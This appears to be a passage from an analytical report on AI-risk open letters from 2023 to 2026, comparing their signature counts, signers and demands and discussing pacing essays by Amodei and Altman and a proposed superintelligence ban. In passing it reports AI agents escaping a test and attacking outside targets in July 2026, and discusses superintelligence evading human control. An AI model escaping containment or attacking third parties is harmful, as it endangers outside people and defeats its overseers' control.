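| Signers | 5 current and 8 former employees | Current and former employees of four companies | Employees, including heads of research and one chief executive |
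| Request | Freedom to criticise employers over risks | A state law on the largest models | Government support for tools to slow AI development |
| Employers | OpenAI had its own hotline and committee | OpenAI opposed the bill | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter |

Hiring can explain only part of the rise from 120 signatories to 1,134. The companies do not publish how many of their staff work on frontier models, so the exact share who signed is unknown. For that share to have stayed the same, the workforce would have had to grow about nine and a half times in 22 months, and by more than that because the earlier list included former employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have hired very quickly, but Google and Meta, which employ far more people, have not grown by anything like that factor.

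Hiring also changes the kind of people who work at a company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. Each such recruit adds a likely signer at the company, even if no one in the industry has become more worried.

The companies' approval probably matters more than hiring. As with the extinction statement, staff at Anthropic risked nothing by signing the same text as their chief executive, and an ambitious employee may have found it awkward not to sign. Google and Meta had not endorsed the text, although their staff could see that some of their own senior managers had signed. Signatures from Google and Meta staff are therefore better evidence of concern than those from Anthropic, but much weaker evidence than those of the OpenAI staff who signed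 anonymously in 2024.

A list can also grow because signing is safer when others have signed, even if nobody has become more worried. This should have brought many late signers, because signing was safest once the list was public and two companies had endorsed it, but only 252 more people signed, an increase of 22 per cent. Organisers had probably already reached most of the employees willing to sign.

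It is hard to say how much of the rise remains after accounting for all this. In March 2023 no head of a leading laboratory would sign a call to slow down, but three years later two companies officially supported preparing for a slowdown. The two companies had become more willing to discuss one, perhaps partly because an international arrangement would bind their rivals too.

Resignations are a better measure of concern than letters because the employee gives up much more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company in early September 2026. Anderson Morris's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* reports Coxon's claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before the decade is out. The same week, Joe Benton, who had worked on one of Anthropic's safety teams, published his reasons for leaving. Associated Press' *Anthropic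 CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes his view that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Two departures cannot show what thousands of colleagues think, but Benton's account suggests why so many people might sign a letter asking governments to solve the problem.

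### What Amodei and Altman wrote in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay that looked back at the earlier warnings and argued that public concern had faded at the wrong time. He believed "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language borrowed from religion or science fiction, and that people had since turned to talking about opportunity. Yet he thought serious danger was much nearer than it had been three years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

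On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun helping to build the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of more capable agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

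The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes three steps that Amodei proposed. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the evaluators could check whether each company follows its own safety practices during training and at release. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while keeping advanced chips from China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for others.

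Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators at OpenAI too, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who had not signed the extinction statement, welcomed "deliberate pacing". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a longer statement in which Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping. He added that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable.

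Both men published again on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on an essay of 22 November by Pachocki, who had signed the July letter.

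OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Companies could use perplexity to compare their models if they all tested them on the same texts. But further training on tasks such as programming can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

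Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought the essay was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026). That is harsh, but a limit that rises with confidence in the safeguards restrains very little if the company that wants to continue also judges that confidence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

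In his second, more concrete essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and a slower pace overall. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a more powerful one, and regulators could block training or deployment. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait, and it moved the start of its next large training run from November to January.

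These essays go well beyond the signatures of May 2023, when Altman and Amodei merely endorsed another organisation's sentence. They wrote the 2026 texts themselves, so there is less doubt about what they meant, and they described measures that a company can carry out or fail to carry out. OpenAI had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it says came at a "real competitive cost".

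In a May 2023 note proposing an international safety body, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, they also argued that stopping would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Earlier that year, OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. In 2023 they had not accepted that never building it might be the right choice.

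It remains unclear how much the companies gave up by making these commitments. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that no outsider had seen the original date for the training run or could check the new one, and that Anthropic had released new models in September and early November as usual. The blog also found that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. The delay was therefore less newsworthy when announced, but easier to believe, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason. ANI's *Human control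 must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a similar observation by *The Washington Post*, that the leading companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small without really arguing for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expected that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible so that governments could use the time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but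 has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

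## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in force at least until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". A prohibition sounds more drastic than a pause, which Amodei called "infeasible and undesirable" thirteen months later.

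The preamble is three times as long as the demand. It begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then turns to the companies that openly intend to build superintelligence within a decade. It lists worries about people losing their economic value, freedom, dignity and control over events, about threats to national security, and possibly about human extinction. A signer who cares about only one of these can still agree with the demand.

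### Two conditions and no end date

Under the first condition, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, so a convincing method on paper wouldn't be enough if the companies seemed unlikely to follow it. The text leaves open how broad the consensus must be, which scientists count, and who would ask them.

The second condition gives the public a separate veto. Even if every expert thought a superintelligence safe, it would remain prohibited as long as most people did not want it, and public support could not make up for experts' doubts. The institute did not specify whether buy-in means a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good result in an opinion poll, or which countries it would be needed in. Strictly read, both conditions are only minimum requirements, so the signers don't ask for the ban to be lifted once they are met.

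The institute had some evidence of public opposition from a survey of 2,000 American adults, which it published two days before the launch (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Hardin's press release, 64 per cent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent probably include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race with rules.

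Companies can also try to create public buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembered hearing things there like "We need to sell the public on AGI, otherwise they'll be angry", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The second condition would therefore be weak protection on its own against a good advertising campaign.

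The statement has no end date, unlike the pause letter, which had asked for six months, and it covers only one kind of system, which nobody had yet built. When it came out, a company could have accepted it in full and kept training its next chatbot, as long as it had no reason to think the chatbot might outperform everybody at nearly everything. In Diario Extra's *Piden poner fin al desarrollo de la superinteligencia artificial*, Tegmark said that people can want more powerful AI tools, for curing cancer for example, and still oppose superintelligence. It made no difference to him whether superintelligence was two years away or fifteen.

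Mowshowitz placed the statement between the two 2023 texts because it asks for more than attention to a risk but less than a halt. He had declined to sign the pause letter but signed this statement.

The signers disagreed about whether the prohibition was temporary or permanent. Stuart Russell saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which suggests that somebody could one day meet it. The actor Stephen Fry thought that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If he is right, scientists can never honestly agree that it will be controllable, and the prohibition is permanent. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". People who wanted a permanent ban and people who wanted a safety test could both accept the statement's wording, much as signers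 of the extinction statement could disagree about the size of the risk.

### Who was on the launch list

The Future of Life Institute advertised five Nobel laureates among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton is the only one who won for work related to AI. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for work on the forces inside atomic nuclei, and John Mather won it for work on the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Daron Acemoğlu is an economist who has studied automation. The fifth, Beatrice Fihn, led a campaign against nuclear weapons that won the peace prize in 2017, so strictly the campaign is the laureate. By the end of October the institute counted eight.

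The order in which the organisers displayed the names may reflect whom they hoped to impress. Of the first ten, only the top three, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Russell, are AI scientists. Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson came next, followed by Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama; and the former Democratic congressman Joe Crowley.

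According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the institute included Bannon and Beck to try to appeal to Trump's political movement while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Their signatures are therefore evidence of the institute's recruiting strategy as well as of their own views. The signatures matter politically because a Republican legislator who might ignore a professor in Montreal may well listen to Bannon.

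The religious signers included Moore, the evangelical leader Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Kim warned against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", a mild reservation that leaves room for building it with them. The entertainers included Fry, the musician will.i.am and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Castanet notes that will.i.am has otherwise embraced AI in his music, and that Gordon-Levitt's wife, Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board before Sam Altman briefly lost his job there in 2023. The press release describes Prince Harry and Meghan, whom most headlines named first, as advocates of digital safety.

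Some less famous signers had worked on dangerous technology in government. Jon Wolfsthal, whose job on Obama's National Security Council involved thinking about rules for nuclear weapons, argued that nobody should release a technology that could be smarter and faster than humanity and just as lethal until its developers know that it can't escape human control. The reasoning behind nuclear weapons rules is similar.

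More people signed over the following days. The Future of Life Institute listed Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the singers Kate Bush and Grimes, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and unnamed researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also listed the AI executives Emad Mostaque, who had signed the pause letter, and Peng Zhang, who heads the Chinese developer Z.ai, but no head of a leading American laboratory signed.

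### From 700 names to 134,015

Reports of the launch gave very different numbers of signers. AFP reported more than 700, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* cited the Financial Times's figure of more than 800. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reported more than 2,000. The figures may differ because the public could sign as soon as the statement was released, and the total passed 15,000 that evening. The two lowest figures are probably closest to the size of the list that the institute had assembled by invitation.

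Mowshowitz saw 32,214 signatures when he wrote his post, and Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) reported over 30,000 on 25 October. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 in its newsletter, and the institute's count was almost 65,000 by about the end of the month.

The organisers encouraged this growth with an online kit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, which supplied ready-made posts, a hashtag, and a template to which organisations could add their logos. People could also sign through the campaign group Ekō, and at least 5,000 of those signatures were included in the total. On launch day, a forum user who had shared the Future of Life Institute's text thought that the Ekō route had lighter checks and asked whether its signatures were being counted.

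The Future of Life Institute has since published two totals that don't match. The statement's own page showed 71,390 in late July 2026, but a list of open letters on the institute's main website had already shown 134,015 on 12 February 2026 and still did in August.

The institute doesn't explain the difference of 62,625. Later signatures can't account for it, because the larger figure was online more than five months before the July copy of the smaller one. Ekō's 5,000 signatures can't either, since the smaller figure already includes them. Most likely, the counter on the statement's page had stopped updating, or the saved copy preserved an old value. The smaller figure, 71,390, is only about a tenth higher than the one in the October newsletter, so it would fit the first days of November 2025. The list of letters might also include signatures that partners collected separately.

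The larger figure is probably out of date too, because a petition promoted this heavily is unlikely to have gained no signatures in six months. The exact count today is unknown, but the best estimate is somewhat more than 134,000. Nobody outside the institute can tell how many of those people signed through a partner's petition with lighter checks.

### Dean Ball's objections and the replies

The most substantial criticism came from Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who writes about AI policy. He considered the statement counterproductive and silly, although he said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence was very likely to arrive in under twenty years, and called the use of AI for bioweapons research "a real threat model".

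Mowshowitz set out Ball's argument that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Without worldwide coordination, Ball argued, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible, whatever one country forbade. Worldwide coordination would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power" to enforce the ban, which Ball thought would be worse. In Ball's view, the signers had avoided this choice by leaving out how the ban would work.

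Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd, because Krishnan had also said he did not expect even human-level AI any time soon. If Krishnan is right, a ban on superintelligence would stop nothing for years. His complaint makes more sense if regulators would have to act while systems are still well below superintelligence, because they couldn't tell in advance which training run would reach it.

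Ball also objected to the conditions. He said that he would have kept quiet if the signers had written "we shouldn't do this ever", but the part about waiting for safety worried him because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under such a rule. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. But Ball has a point. A call never to build superintelligence is a moral declaration, like the early calls to abolish slavery, and commits nobody to a procedure. A call to wait until it is safe implies that somebody will judge the evidence, and scientists may have to experiment with systems close to superintelligence to produce that evidence.

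A commenter under Mowshowitz's post doubted that the conditions could ever be met. He asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones, had strong public support and a consensus on safety before people developed it, and he suspected an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. His examples are a little selective, since governments do require proof of safety before a new medicine is sold or a nuclear reactor starts up. But they can first test a medicine on a few volunteers, whereas the signers fear that the first superintelligence may be dangerous as soon as it exists. One person who replied to Ball believed that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz, although he had signed, did not think anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought the best one could do was reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the first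 condition can be met depends on which of these standards scientists would apply.

The key term is vague as well, and the institute used it inconsistently. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's press release of the same day defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat every human at 60 per cent of these tasks would meet only the second definition. The difference would matter a great deal to a company that wants to know whether its next model is legal.

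Mindplex published a blunter attack, in which the ban is well-intentioned but futile, misguided and potentially dangerous.

Supporters mostly defended the vagueness. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people may first declare a value in general terms, to show how many people share it, and work out specific plans later. He also asked why even the version that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark argued that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anybody had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are.

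Tegmark's comparison is enough to justify signing a text without a plan attached, but it does little to show that a plan exists. An inspector in a factory can see a ten-year-old at a loom, but can't tell from outside a data centre whether a training run is about to produce something smarter than everybody. Mowshowitz denied that the only options are building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating an all-powerful authority, though he did not describe a third in any detail either.

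Ball prefers practical, incremental steps. He has argued for something like bank supervision, in which officials watch how a company manages its risks, and against requiring approval for each AI product, as with medicines. He told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". This is his main disagreement with the signers. Reacting works well when a society can recover from its first serious mistake, and the signers who fear extinction don't expect that it could. Ball and Tegmark later debated the question for more than an hour and a half in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. The topics included a licensing agency for AI, liability, biosecurity and the race with China.

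### What a prohibition could look like

The most detailed attempt to supply the missing plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which cites the October statement and describes how governments could carry it out. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where many staff expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, wrote it for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

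They start from a position close to Ball's. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a deal between the two countries with no enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually covers nearly every state.

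The coalition would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would forbid runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The upper limit is low enough to rule out training some models released in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI let anyone download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another one of that size.

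To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police forces would trace existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. That many chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, and many universities and medium-sized companies would exceed that limit.

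Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without asking permission. Single inventions can save even more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would apply to research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could check on them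 through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The coalition would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a country that defied the agreement, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal", which could include sabotage or military force. The halt might last for decades. The researchers suggest lifting it only when there is a field of safety research with a record of success over several years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. These requirements would make the first condition of the October statement much more definite. None of them covers the second condition by giving the public a say, although the researchers note that world leaders may also want to deal with problems such as unemployment first.

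The researchers concede that a government could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a serious answer to Ball, but it depends on superintelligence being likely within a decade or two. If it isn't, the agreement would impose intrusive surveillance to prevent a danger that was unlikely to arrive in that time.

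Ball was therefore largely right about what strict enforcement would take, at least if one accepts these researchers' view of the problem. His phrase "unchecked power" fits less well, because the United States and China would check each other by verifying compliance, though smaller countries would have little influence over either. Supporters of the October statement did not sign this plan, and many of the actors, clergy and broadcasters among them would probably be surprised that their short sentence might lead to a limit of 16 chips. Their signatures are good evidence that they oppose a race to superintelligence, but not that they would accept the restrictions needed to stop one.

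By September 2026 the demand had also reached the United States Senate. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would enforce a prohibition, advised by a board of experts. The bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is much wider than the institute's, since matching people at many tasks is easier than beating all of them at nearly everything. Ball and Krishnan had worried that a ban on a future system would turn into a halt on present ones, and the bill would bring this about by pausing advanced AI development until the agency had written its rules.

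In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. She was responding to Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had written that superintelligence was arriving.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and Team Human

The Future of Life Institute's next collective text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), appeared in March 2026. It covers more than superintelligence, presenting a choice between AI that replaces people in more and more roles and concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and AI that strengthens human abilities, dignity and communities. The institute gathered organisations this time, rather than famous individuals as before.

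The declaration's page displays the logos of about forty organisations, including the technology institute of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen. Ekō also endorsed it, as did campaigns devoted to AI risk such as PauseAI and ControlAI, though such campaigns are a minority. Teachers and actors have reasons to worry about AI that are unrelated to extinction, so the declaration is better evidence of broad unease about AI than of fear of superintelligence. The institute hides the number of signatures on its list of letters, so no comparison with the 134,015 is possible.

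The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which also accompanied this text, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February using pairs of opposing statements. More than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI systems. Results of this kind depend heavily on how the sponsor words the less attractive statement in each pair. The October survey also sampled adults rather than likely voters, so the two polls can't show a trend.

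The Future of Life Institute also held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI, particularly from companion apps.

The autumn's new pledge, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, came from a different group but links to the October statement and repeats its two conditions. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The Future of Life Institute does not list the pledge among its recent projects.

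The pledge's signers call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". A slowdown is milder than a prohibition because it lets companies continue, but this one would apply to advanced AI now, not only to a future kind of system. The plan includes guarding specialised chips, an agreement between the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It resembles a gentler version of the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed. Signers in the United States can give a postcode so that the campaign can send their signature to their representative in Congress.

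The pledge's most prominent signers are video creators, including Mark Rober, with 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with more than 25 million. Team Human advertises a combined audience of over 300 million. That figure counts people once for each channel they follow, and it measures the pledge's potential reach rather than signatures. The creators' reasons for signing vary as much as those of the October signers. The maker of Joseph's Machines pointed to the AI models that broke out of a test and attacked a real company in July 2026. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation.

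## How many signed, and who they were

The table lists ten collective warnings from 2023 to 2026 in order of publication. The running count is the latest known total, and the grades for strength of demand are rough judgements.

| Letter | Launch list | Running count | Who could sign | Strength of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 1,125 | 31,810 (August 2026) | Anybody | High: a halt of at least six months |
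| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 | About 690 (October 2024) | Experts and public figures | Low: attention to a risk |
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | 19 | Closed | Participants in a meeting | Medium: registration, audits and shutdown procedures |
| The Elders' letter, February 2024 | More than 130 | 2,672 (August 2026) | Anybody | Low: a start on global governance |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | None | Current and former staff of AI companies | Low: freedom to criticise employers |
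| Letter on SB 1047, September 2024 | About 120 | None | Current and former staff of AI companies | Medium: safety duties in state law |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 people | More than 300 people (July 2026) | People "of significant standing" | High: binding red lines by the end of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 700 to 800 | 134,015 (August 2026) | Anybody | High: a prohibition with no end date |
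| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 | 1,386 (later in 2026) | Staff of AI companies | Medium: government support for tools to slow AI |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | More than 200 | 499 (19 October 2026) | Researchers in AI and cybersecurity | Medium: containment and incident reports |

Most of these numbers cannot be compared with one another. The pause letter launched with 1,125 names and Pacing the Frontier with 1,134, but anybody could sign the pause letter, whereas only employees of a few companies could sign Pacing the Frontier. A thousand names from such a small pool are much more remarkable, even allowing for the employers who endorsed the text. On the day the extinction statement came out, Goudarzi (2023) mentioned its 350 names and the pause letter's 1,000 in neighbouring paragraphs. A reader could easily have concluded that support had fallen by two thirds in two months,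 but the extinction statement had fewer names because its organisers wanted a different kind of list.

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement are the best pair to compare, because the same institute organised both, collected names in advance and opened its signing form to the public when each text came out.

### The same two letters, counted five ways

At launch, the pause letter had 1,125 names and the superintelligence statement had between 700 and a little over 800, or 29 to 38 per cent fewer. The higher figure appears in The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, although the article also mentions signers from religion, the media and politics, not only tech leaders.

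The true decline was probably smaller, because not everyone on the March list had been invited. Career Settler's blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) reproduces the list in order. Number 50 is a doctoral student, number 53 is an executive coach, and number 68 is the head of Getty Images, who is also number 13. Number 234 calls himself a "Perpetual Autodidact". Such people most likely found the form themselves. But 325 of the 1,125 would have to be uninvited to account for the whole decline, and only about ten of the first 237 entries name no organisation. So the launch list probably did get shorter, though the 2025 signers also endorsed a much stronger demand.

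The running counts point the other way, and by how much depends on the arithmetic.

| Way of counting | Pause letter | Superintelligence statement | Statement divided by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest totals | 31,810 | 134,015 | 4.2 |
| Average per month open, to August 2026 | About 780 | About 13,400 | 17 |
| Total about three days after launch | Over 30,000 | Over 30,000 | About 1 |
| Average per day until growth nearly stopped | About 10,000 | About 1,200 | 0.1 |
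| Total on each letter's own page, without Ekō's 5,000 | 31,810 | 66,390 | 2.1 |

Signatures per month are a misleading way to compare the pause letter with the superintelligence statement, because nearly all the signatures on the pause letter arrived within days. By August 2026 the letter had been open for 41 months and the statement for ten, so dividing the totals by those months makes the statement look seventeen times as popular. The letter's average falls with every month that brings few new signatures, even if nobody changes their mind.

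Counting only the days until a letter stopped growing reverses the result. The pause letter gained about 30,000 signatures in three days, or about 10,000 a day. The superintelligence statement took up to 113 days to reach 134,015, or about 1,200 a day. This calculation is no better, since a letter can get a lower rate because it kept attracting people.

The most informative comparison is between the two letters' totals a few days after release, which were about the same. On 31 March 2023, two or three days after the pause letter came out, the Future of Life Institute claimed over 30,000 signers in its newsletter. On 25 October 2025, three days after the superintelligence statement came out, Mindplex also reported over 30,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, had reported more than 29,000 in the same week. The comparison is loose because the figures are round numbers and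 the March total had not been fully checked. The organiser was also much larger in 2025, so an equal total may mean that a given reader was less likely to sign.

After that, the pause letter gained fewer than 2,000 more names in over three years, while the superintelligence statement roughly doubled its total by the end of October and doubled it again by February. In between, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (60,000 or more subscribers), a YouTube video, social media posts and Ekō's petition promoted the statement.

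Nobody has published how many signatures came from each source, so any subtraction is rough. The statement's page, which the Future of Life Institute maintains, shows 71,390 signatures, or 66,390 without the 5,000 from Ekō. If a fifth of the newsletter's subscribers signed because it asked them to, which is a generous guess, subtracting those 12,000 leaves about 54,000, or 1.7 times the pause letter's total. The video and the social media posts might account for much of the rest. Some of the pause letter's signers also came from the institute's newsletter, but the letter's total still includes them.

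The other 62,625 signatures, which appear in the institute's list of letters but not on the statement's page, matter more than any of these corrections because including them doubles the answer. If they came from partners' petitions, they reflect the partners' mailing lists more than support for the statement. The seventeenfold figure is an artefact of the division. Depending on what is subtracted, the statement drew between one and four times as much public support as the pause letter.

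### Backgrounds

The lists also differ in who signed. The next table sorts the first hundred people on the March 2023 list, as Career Settler copied it, and the first hundred on the Center for AI Safety's list of 31 May 2023, the day after its launch. Each person counts once, under the post their entry gives. Anyone whose entry names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including DeepMind), Microsoft or Meta counts as staff of a large AI company, even if they are also a professor. The October 2025 column instead covers the 25 signers whom Hardin named in the press release, not counting the institute's own leaders.

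| Background | March 2023, first 100 | May 2023, first 100 | October 2025, 25 named signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics in AI, computing or robotics | 30 | 39 | 3 |
| Other academics | 25 | 21 | 4 |
| Staff of the five large AI companies | 4 | 26 | 0 |
| Other business people and independents | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-profits and campaigns | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Politicians, officials and officers | 1 | 3 | 5 |
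| Religious leaders and advisers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Entertainers, broadcasters and royalty | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Some entries could go in more than one row. Max Tegmark is a physicist who does AI research, and the head of a Montreal AI institute runs a non-profit full of academics. Classifying such entries differently would change most of the numbers by two or three.

Academics made up 55 of the first hundred signatories in March and 60 in May. The business signatories in March were mostly founders and executives from outside the AI laboratories, such as the heads of Getty Images and the payments company Ripple, who did not run the training of AI models. In May, the organisers could put forward people who did. The number of staff from the large AI companies rose from four in March, three DeepMind researchers and a head of design at Meta, to 26 in May.

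Organisers decide which signers to list first, partly for publicity. The October column therefore shows whom the Future of Life Institute most wanted journalists to notice, and doesn't describe all 700 or 800 signers, who may well have included hundreds of AI researchers. A fair comparison is the Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023, which named fifteen signers besides its own director. Seven were academics in AI or computing, seven worked for AI companies and one was a former president of Estonia. In October 2025, three of the 25 were AI scientists and none worked for an AI company.

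The range of signatories began to widen earlier than this suggests. The musician Grimes was on the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 list by its second day. By October 2024 the center had added the actor Ramy Youssef, an official of the World Council of Churches, the American congressman Ted Lieu, a former prime minister of Nepal and an Apollo 9 astronaut. They were listed among hundreds of professors, and few newspapers mentioned them.

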